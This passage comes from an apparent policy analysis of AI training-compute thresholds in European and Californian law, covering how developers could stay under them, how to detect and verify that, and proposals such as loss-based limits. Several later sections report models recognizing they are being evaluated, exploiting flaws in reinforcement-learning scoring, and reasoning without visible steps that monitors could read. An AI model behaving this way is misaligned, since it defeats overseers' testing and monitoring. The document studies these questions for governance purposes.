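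Distillation gives developers more room to stay below a threshold. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a company that trains a strong "teacher" model with more than 10^25 operations but never offers it in Europe, then sells a distilled "student" model trained with fewer. The teacher's training does not count toward the student's total. Harned thought this strategy might fail because the AI Act also lets the Commission classify models by their capabilities.

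The American state laws treat distillation differently because they apply to developers. A company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. If it sells only a smaller student model, it avoids the transparency report but still has its other duties.

A developer can also start from an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning begins to measurably improve general performance, by about 2 percent, once it uses about 14 percent as much compute as the original training. The European threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model is one-third of the original compute, so a company can measurably improve someone else's model without taking on a provider's duties. In model expansion, a developer enlarges a smaller model it has already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos thought it was unclear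 whether President Biden's 2023 order counted the compute from both stages of training.

Their estimates suggest that some of these methods could move a model across a legal line:

| Method | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Reusing a trained model, including distillation | Up to about 10 times |
| Expanding a smaller model | 20 to 76 percent |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to run the finished model | About 100 times |

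A tenfold reduction in compute would bring a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch down to 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold. These figures are rough because they come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

The thresholds apply to one model at a time, but work can be divided among several. Harned describes a system in which six openly available language models receive one another's answers. Together they beat GPT-4o on a test of following instructions, although each had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. It is unclear whether the law should treat such a system as one model or six. It is also unclear how the law applies when related companies each do part of the training, because California's definition of a frontier developer refers to whoever used the computing power.

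Developers have ordinary reasons to use all of these methods. Distillation produces models that are cheaper to run, and fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than training a new one. A company's use of one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that it was trying to avoid a law.

### Compute is a cost

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball explained why compute differs from the quantities in many other threshold laws. Companies generally want to grow, so a firm that stops at 49 employees looks suspicious. But compute is an expense, and developers try to reduce it whether or not a law exists. Ball concluded that a threshold gives them one more reason to reduce it.

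Ball cited an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters. Companies have reason to make improvements like that even without a legal threshold.

The argument is weaker for the largest developers, because greater efficiency doesn't always reduce total compute. A company that learns to train the same model with half the compute may use the other half to improve the model. Kumar and Manning expected the number of models above each threshold to keep growing as companies put more money into large training runs. If a developer with plenty of chips and money kept stopping just under 10^25, efficiency alone would not explain it.

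DeepSeek-V3's low compute total could be mistaken for an attempt to avoid the AI Act. Its pretraining took about a third of the European threshold, but American export controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to save compute by limiting their access to advanced chips. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons, a law firm that publishes legal news, that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute." The export controls may have helped keep the model below the European threshold even if DeepSeek wasn't trying to avoid the AI Act.

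One could also ask whether Anthropic kept some Claude models below 10^26 operations on purpose. But Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold that would cover more of its models, which a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do.

### Is it worth staying below?

A developer that shrinks a training run to stay below a threshold saves money on compute but gets a weaker model. Harned reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of 10^25 operations at $7 million to $10 million and the cost of 10^26 at $70 million to $100 million. These figures date from about 2024, and computing has become cheaper since.

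The loss of capability can also be put in terms of time, using Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold gain in efficiency each year. For a developer that cuts a planned run to 10^25 operations:

| Planned compute | Spending avoided, at Clark's prices | Progress given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | $1.4–2 million | about 1 month |
| 2 × 10^25 | $7–10 million | about 5 months |
| 5 × 10^25 | $28–40 million | about 11 months |
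| 10^26 | $63–90 million | about 15 months |

That rate is very uncertain, but the table shows that developers slightly over the line would be most tempted to get under it, because they would give up little. A developer that wants a leading model would fall far behind if it stayed under the line.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the European or state duties cost the developer of a very large model. If they cost $2 million, they would add 20 to 29 percent to the price of a training run at the European threshold, but only 2 to 3 percent at the American one. Compliance would have to cost much more than this before a company gained by giving up a year of progress to stay below a threshold.

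The incentive to stay below a threshold also depends on whether the law applies to the model or the developer. Under the European rules, each new model above 10^25 brings its own duties, so a company may have a reason to stay below the threshold every time it trains one. Under the state laws, a company that has already crossed 10^26 gains little by keeping its next model below it. The incentive is strongest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue that has never crossed the state threshold, because its first model above it would make the company a large frontier developer.

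A company might care more about keeping its safety tests private, avoiding bad publicity or releasing a model quickly than about saving money. California's maximum civil penalty of $1 million is small next to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, so a company that only wanted to save money might do better to risk the penalty than to train a weaker model.

### Has any developer done it?

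There is no public evidence that any developer has designed a training run to stay below a legal compute threshold. No company has admitted it, and no leaked document, court case or statistical study shows it.

humanxai (2026), a compliance blog, advises companies that modify existing models to set their compute budget below the regulatory threshold. This shows that the idea is in circulation, but not that anyone has acted on it.

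A model just under a threshold doesn't prove that its developer stayed there on purpose, either. Epoch AI, which tracks large AI models, lists Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B as trained with slightly less than the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta released Llama-3 70B in April 2024, more than a year before the European duties began. Three months later it released Llama 3.1 405B, which took almost four times the threshold. This suggests that Meta wasn't trying to stay below it.

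The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because a company could quietly cut a run short and outsiders would probably never know.

### How to test for bunching

Tuttle's study of crack cases suggests a way to look for avoidance without knowing developers' motives. The law gives developers a reason to stop just short of 10^25, so avoidance should leave unusually many models just below that line and unusually few just above it. General efforts to save compute would lower many models' totals but would give developers no reason to stop just below the line.

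A researcher would calculate each model's total compute under the legal counting rules, then sort the models into bands. Because compute varies so widely, the top of each band should exceed the bottom by the same percentage, perhaps 26 percent, which gives ten bands for every tenfold increase. The band just below the European threshold would run from 7.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 operations, and the one just above it from 10^25 to 1.26 × 10^25. The number of models in bands further away would show how many to expect in these two.

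If the law causes clustering at a threshold, the clustering should also change when the law does. Crack weights began to cluster at 280 grams only after Congress moved the threshold there. Any clustering at the European threshold should have grown between the law's adoption in 2024 and the start of fines in August 2026, perhaps gradually, because companies plan large training runs months ahead. Any clustering that the law caused at 10^26 should have faded in 2025, after President Trump revoked the federal order, and returned when California's duties began in 2026.

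To rule out a preference for round numbers, the researcher could check for clusters at 10^24, which has no legal significance, and among models that nobody offers in Europe. It would also help to know how large a training run each developer could have carried out. Garicano and colleagues found that French firms with just under 50 employees were unusually productive, as one would expect if some of them would otherwise have grown. In AI, avoidance would be more plausible if the models just below the threshold came from companies with enough chips for much larger runs.

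The test would miss some forms of avoidance. For example, a distilled model might use a tenth of the threshold, far below the band the researcher was examining.

The larger problem is the number of models. Tuttle had thousands of crack cases, while Kumar and Manning counted only about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025. Suppose that without the law there would be ten models in the band just below the European threshold and eight in the band just above. These figures are invented, and probably generous:

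| | No avoidance | A quarter of developers above the line cut back | Three-quarters cut back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models just below | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Models just above | 8 | 6 | 2 |

By chance alone, the lower band would contain 12 or more models about 30 percent of the time, so a researcher could not tell if a quarter of developers had reduced compute to stay below the threshold. The lower band would contain 16 or more models about 5 percent of the time, and the upper band would contain two or fewer about 1 percent of the time, so only very widespread avoidance would be detectable. The growth that Kumar and Manning forecast would make the test more powerful, but most of the new models could be far from the threshold.

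### Secret and self-reported totals

Even with enough models, the researcher would need accurate compute totals, which most leading companies keep secret. Epoch AI looks for undisclosed models above 10^25 by finding test scores that match those of models known to have used that much compute. This method is sensible for finding large models but poor for detecting avoidance, because it could put a model on the wrong side of the line if the company reached the same score with less compute. Its estimates would also need to be accurate to within about 26 percent to put models in the right band.

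Epoch AI counts only publicly announced, notable models whose compute it can estimate. For thresholds well below the compute of the most advanced models, it says the true number of models above the threshold could easily be four times higher. If a company deliberately trained a smaller model, that model might also attract less attention and be missing from the data.

The European Commission has better information, but mostly about models above the threshold. It could use developers' notices to detect that there are fewer models than expected just above the threshold, but not that there are more than expected just below it. For that, the Commission would also need to request the technical documentation of models whose developers had not notified it.

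Companies report their own compute totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to verify those totals. A cluster of reported totals just below a threshold could therefore mean that developers had trained smaller models, or that they had trained the same models and reported smaller numbers. In France, economists could distinguish real changes from misreporting because payroll records gave them a second count of employees that employers could not easily change.

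The nearest equivalent for AI is the billing records of cloud companies, which already show what kinds of chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari considers this kind of monitoring possible now, but each provider sees only its own customers, and the records leave out companies that train models in their own data centers. Electricity meters cover those data centers too, but meter readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

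A meter built into the chip would measure compute more directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone determined to cheat could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

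## How can a threshold be written so that it is harder to game and easier to correct?

Better meters would help regulators catch a false compute total, but they would not fix a threshold that is set at the wrong number or measures the wrong thing. To fix that, lawmakers have to write the threshold differently.

Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to state the outcome they want first and then fit the threshold to it. One law might then need several thresholds. Compute suits a duty to test a model before release, because the developer knows the amount in advance, while the number of users might suit a duty to report accidents afterward. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. An early decision had lasting effects in the crack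 law too, where Congress chose the weights in a few weeks and kept them for 24 years.

### Lowering the line to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 operations a starting point, according to 凤凰网. Its June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, combines a lower compute threshold with a test of company size. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

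These four invented companies earn all their money from AI:

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | Research spending | Under SB 53 | Under Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| E | 2 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Lighter tier | Covered |
| F | 3 × 10^25 | $80 million | $150 million | Not covered | Not covered |
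| G | 8 × 10^24 | $5 billion | $2 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

Company D shows what the lower number adds, and Company E, which has plenty of investment but no sales, shows what the spending test adds.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has led the opposition to the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that rules meant for advanced AI would reach developers of much weaker systems, and that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. He said the leading models took about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26, so his comparison does not hold for one leading developer.

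The size test also addresses part of the complaint, since company F would owe nothing. Sacks's argument about the future is stronger. In an October post, he wrote that a draft federal bill he attributed to Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). If spending on AI keeps growing, more companies will pass $1 billion, just as more models will pass 10^25.

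Anthropic would also attach heavier consequences to crossing the threshold. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan that would let a government stop a release and fine a company in proportion to its global revenue. California's maximum penalty is $1 million. The heavier consequences would give a developer near the threshold much more reason to stay under it.

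A lower number will also go out of date. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of efficiency gains, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10^26. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore fix today's law for a year or two. Developers would also gain by trimming runs to stay below the new threshold, just as the cluster of crack cases moved when the threshold changed from 50 to 280 grams.

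### Who changes the number next time?

European law lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within a few months. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

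The U.S. Sentencing Commission could change its guidelines unless Congress objected, but it could only recommend changes to the mandatory minimums. Congress took 15 years to act on the first recommendation. California has also given its department only the power to recommend changes to its compute threshold, which is likely to become outdated faster than the drug quantities did.

Agencies can also be wrong or yield to pressure from the companies they regulate, and frequent changes to the number give developers less notice. A regulator could announce each change a year before it applies and leave earlier models under the old rule. If California alone moved to 10^25, developers would no longer have one number to follow under the three state laws.

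*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article, recommends that any compute threshold come with a mechanism for updating it, but does not prescribe a design. One option is to write a schedule into the law. Suppose a legislature starts at 10^26 operations and divides the threshold by three every year to allow for better algorithms. After two years, the threshold is 1.1 × 10^25. If efficiency has in fact improved sixfold a year, the original capability now takes 2.8 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is four times too high. A fixed threshold would be 36 times too high. But if efficiency has not improved at all, the scheduled threshold is nine times too low and will cover models weaker than any the legislature had in mind.

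Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, a related measure that adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the algorithms. They consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. A regulator would have to estimate each developer's efficiency, which companies guard closely and outsiders have often misjudged.

A legislature could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run to date, say one-tenth of it. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This would keep the law aimed at a small group of leading developers, which is also the aim of the European definition of high-impact capabilities. But if one company then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. A rival that had used 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, although its model was no less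 dangerous than before. The rule would also depend on a figure that the largest developer may keep secret. It would suit SB 53 poorly, because that law is concerned with a fixed amount of harm.

Lawmakers could also make the threshold expire after a set period, such as three years. Supporters of the old number would then need a majority to keep it, whereas in the cocaine debate they only had to prevent a majority from changing it. If the legislature deadlocked, there would be no threshold at all, so the law would need a fallback, such as a number set by the regulator.

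### Duties that rise gradually

Correcting the number leaves the cliff in place. A legislature can make it smaller by phasing duties in as compute increases.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.04 × 10^25 operations. If it cuts the run by 5 percent, to 9.88 × 10^24, it falls just below the European threshold. Now compare three laws, each of which costs the developer of a very large model $2 million. The first imposes the whole cost at 10^25. The second has four steps of $500,000, at 5 × 10^24, 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. The third raises the cost smoothly over the same range, by an equal amount for each equal percentage increase in compute:

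cost = $2 million × log₂(compute ÷ 5 × 10^24) ÷ 3

| Schedule | Cost of planned run | Cost after the cut | Saved by cutting 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Four steps | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Smooth rise | $704,000 | $655,000 | $49,000 |

At the efficiency rate used earlier, the cut sets the developer back about ten days of progress. Many companies would accept that for $2 million, but few would for $49,000. The developer also saves some money on computing, but that saving is the same under all three laws.

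Some duties can increase gradually more easily than others. A law can require more hours of testing or more outside evaluators for a larger model, but a company either reports an accident or doesn't. Steps are therefore more realistic than a smooth rise, though the burden still jumps at each step. To keep the average burden the same, a graded law also has to start lower than a single threshold, which brings in more small developers. In the example, the law costs the developer of a run of 6 × 10^24 operations nothing under the single threshold and $500,000 under the steps.

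Danger also doesn't have to rise gradually with compute. *The role of compute thresholds* cites GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose accuracy in arithmetic stayed close to zero in smaller versions, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored. If some are real, a schedule of requirements that rises smoothly with compute will be too lenient for a model just past the jump.

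The sentencing guidelines graded sentences by drug weight, but the mandatory minimums still made sentences jump at fixed weights. A graded AI law would have the same weakness if one severe duty, such as a government veto over release, still began at a single number. The guidelines also extended the 100-to-1 ratio to weights that Congress had not addressed. Grading reduces the benefit of staying just under a threshold, but it makes more of the law's burden depend on compute, which is only a proxy for danger. It therefore makes most sense where compute tracks danger reasonably well.

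### Compute as a first filter

If compute is a poor measure of danger, regulation should rely on it less. Heim and Koessler would therefore use it as a filter to select models for testing, and base the safeguards on the test results. They would accept some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

The European rules come closest to this design, since a provider can rebut the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate a model below the line. But the heavier duties begin at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, before anyone has tested the model. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June instead targets models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and uses measures of size to identify the largest developers. Developers would test for a defined set of these risks, show how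 they had reduced them and answer to an agency that could act on the results.

Capability tests are closer than compute to what the law is meant to regulate, but any passing score is another threshold, and the developer benefits from a low result. Careless testing can produce a low result as easily as cheating can, because a model given little time and few tools will show less of what it can do. The model may also recognize that it is being tested. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of four recent Claude models for awareness that it was being evaluated, so its good behavior in tests may partly reflect that awareness. A regulator that relies on test results needs its own testers, or at least the power to repeat a developer's tests with more effort.

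Discretion helps only if officials use it, and courts rarely applied the 2010 sentencing provisions on violence and role, which were supposed to make drug weight matter less. The Commission's power to designate AI models below 10^25 FLOP could also be rarely used, because the Commission would have to find the model, gather evidence on it and defend the decision. For a model above the threshold, the provider has to notify the Commission.

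A law could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to test a few randomly chosen, widely used models below the threshold every year. The tests would catch some dangerous models and give an estimate of how many the threshold misses. Hooker's dispute with Heim and Koessler depends on that number, which nobody has measured.

*The role of compute thresholds* also describes a use of compute that needs no fixed threshold. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, a court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen the danger. The plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the case. This rule avoids an abrupt legal change at a set amount of compute, but it applies only after the harm and gives developers little notice of what they must do.

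### Counting what developers leave out

A compute threshold used as a filter still depends on developers reporting their total honestly. Lawmakers can write a rule for each known gap, such as whether to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, or how to treat several companies that each carry out part of the training. They can also adopt a general anti-avoidance rule, as many tax systems do, to let authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to get under the threshold.

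A general rule can reach methods that nobody foresaw, but here it would be hard to apply. Developers have good commercial reasons to distill models, reuse old ones and stop training early, so a regulator could rarely prove that avoiding the law was the main purpose. Internal emails might reveal that purpose in a few cases. A specific rule is easier to apply but also easier to design around, as Nvidia showed when it slowed the connections on its chips.

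Counting more compute can also bring too many models under the rules. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^25 operations and distills it into 50 small models, each of which takes 10^23. If the teacher's compute counts toward each small model, all 50 exceed the European threshold, including one that only sorts customer emails. If none of it counts, a small model with most of the teacher's abilities may escape the rules. A workable compromise would be to require developers to report and test any model distilled from one above the threshold, and to apply the heavier duties only to those that prove dangerous.

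Drug conspiracy law lets prosecutors add together the quantities handled by different people. This prevents dealers from avoiding a threshold by dividing a large supply among many people, but it also gives prosecutors too much freedom to reach the mandatory minimum. An AI law can add up the compute of a company and its affiliates without giving officials that much freedom if it fixes the counting rules in advance and requires developers to keep logs.

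An independent check on the logs matters as much as who keeps them. The cluster of crack cases at 280 grams appears to have shrunk after *Alleyne* made prosecutors prove the weight to a jury, although the estimate is imprecise. In AI, the developer reports the compute, so the developer is the one an outsider has to check. A regulator could compare the reported total with cloud bills or with the number of chips and the hours they ran, much as economists compared French companies' declared headcounts with their payroll records. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to 机器之心. Their main job is to test unreleased models, but their access could also let them read the training logs. For now, this access depends on the companies' own promises.

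### Regulating the company

Some proposals would give compute less weight or none, and would instead apply the law to companies above a certain size. Dean Ball called compute thresholds ineffective in 2024, and he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan later argued for rules that apply to large AI developers as companies, with research spending as a possible trigger. An earlier transparency framework from Anthropic also relied on company size, with suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

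A trigger based on a company's revenue or research spending removes most of the incentive to shrink a training run. A company that spends $4 billion a year on research is covered whether its next model takes 9 × 10^24 operations to train or 10^26. Its duties can extend to how it stores model parameters, protects whistleblowers and uses unreleased models internally, none of which depends on the size of one model. Accountants already check revenue and spending, and those figures stay accurate when algorithms improve.

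A company test misses small companies with dangerous models. A team with $50 million could distill a stronger model or find a much better training method, and the test would not cover it. Capability also gets cheaper over time, so the number of such teams should grow. Anthropic now proposes combining the test with a compute threshold, which makes this problem worse because a company has no duties unless it meets both. A law that covered anyone who met either test would miss fewer models but would impose duties on many companies with harmless ones.

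Companies can also adjust their accounts. A search company that builds a language model into its main product has to decide how much of its advertising revenue counts as AI revenue, and a chip maker could classify the same engineers as either hardware or AI researchers. The behavior of the French employers who declared exactly 49 workers suggests that some companies would choose whichever figure keeps them below the threshold. But a company with billions in AI revenue cannot plausibly report less than $500 million, so only companies near the threshold would be tempted, and those are unlikely to be the leading ones.

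A test based on the company resembles what the House subcommittee said it wanted in 1986, which was to target people by their role in the drug trade. Drug weight failed as a measure of role partly because couriers carried more than their managers. A company's size does at least describe the company, but it better indicates whether a developer can afford safety work than whether its models make that work necessary.

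### A limit on pretraining loss

The most recent proposal would replace compute with a measure of what training achieved. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22 by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use perplexity in shared safety standards. It reports the results of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code that the company had kept out of training.

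Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss is the same measure on a different scale:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token) = ln(perplexity)

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to train past each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a specific milestone. This is much stricter than any compute threshold now in law. SB 53 lets a developer exceed 10^26 operations as long as it meets its duties, while Pachocki's proposal would have it pause training until it reached the milestone. Developers would adopt these limits voluntarily, but a legislature could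 use the same measurements more mildly, to decide when a model must be tested.

Unlike a compute threshold, a loss threshold still covers a model if its developer finds a better algorithm and reaches the same loss with a sixth of the operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face incident, who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. Pachocki also valued perplexity because it sums up broad ability in one number and is available before reinforcement learning begins, so it could give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. But perplexity, unlike compute, cannot be known before pretraining.

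Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact and that OpenAI admits the set of test text is small. According to 机器之心, METR did not find an equal acceleration in OpenAI's scores on capability tests, so a given fall in loss does not always mean the same gain in ability.

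*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties named in Pachocki's essay. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare, a loss figure does not show what a model can do, the measure leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. The published figures illustrate the first difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index are close, at 176.4 and 179.4. The companies measured loss on different text and may also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fix this fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text.

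### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan replied on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

It does not register reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, though o3 is the more capable model.

Pretraining loss is also easy to game. 机器之心 lists some of the methods Kaplan had in mind. A developer can change how it slows the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training goal, or switch to a method that does not predict the next token. The reported loss gets worse, but the finished model may be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the loss, so a bad figure does not hurt the company. To get a bad score on a broad test of the finished model, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching a lie.

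Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of gaming. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that had plausible technical reasons for changing its training method. Any limit therefore needs auditors who can read the training code and run some further training to bring out hidden ability.

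Kaplan's third drawback is that a company that complied by not improving its pretraining would put its effort into reinforcement learning instead, perhaps by training a smaller base model much harder. He considers this riskier. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a high score, so the model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's finding that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

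He supported this with results from an automated audit for misaligned behavior, in which lower scores are better. The four models went through later training at the same time and are listed from the smallest base model to the largest:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The stronger base models behaved better, but four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested. Stronger models also pose a risk, since OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepted this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company is neutral, because any limit would bind both.

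The third objection also applies to compute thresholds. A law that counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would push developers toward reinforcement learning in the same way. The European and state laws count both, so moving operations from one stage to the other doesn't lower a developer's total. But if an operation used for reinforcement learning now adds more capability than one used for pretraining, a developer trying to stay below the threshold would still choose reinforcement learning.

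Larsen and colleagues raise a problem that Kaplan's list leaves out. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, and the company would accumulate them. If the company later dropped the limit, or if someone stole the algorithms, capabilities could jump suddenly. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal because they think that a delay is useful even if some of the progress returns later, and that developers can improve a rough standard once they have agreed on one. They would like it better if the proposal also restricted the search for new algorithms.

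Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's capability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He links these measures to an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a company should wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop stronger ones. That pause would give evaluators time to test the model when its use inside the company may matter most.

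A broad capability score would be harder to fake than loss, but it would also need detailed rules. In its published comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at publicly available settings, so the three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect the difference in settings. A legal threshold of this kind would have to specify which tests to run, how long the model may work on each and who runs them. The regulator would also have to replace tests as models solved them.
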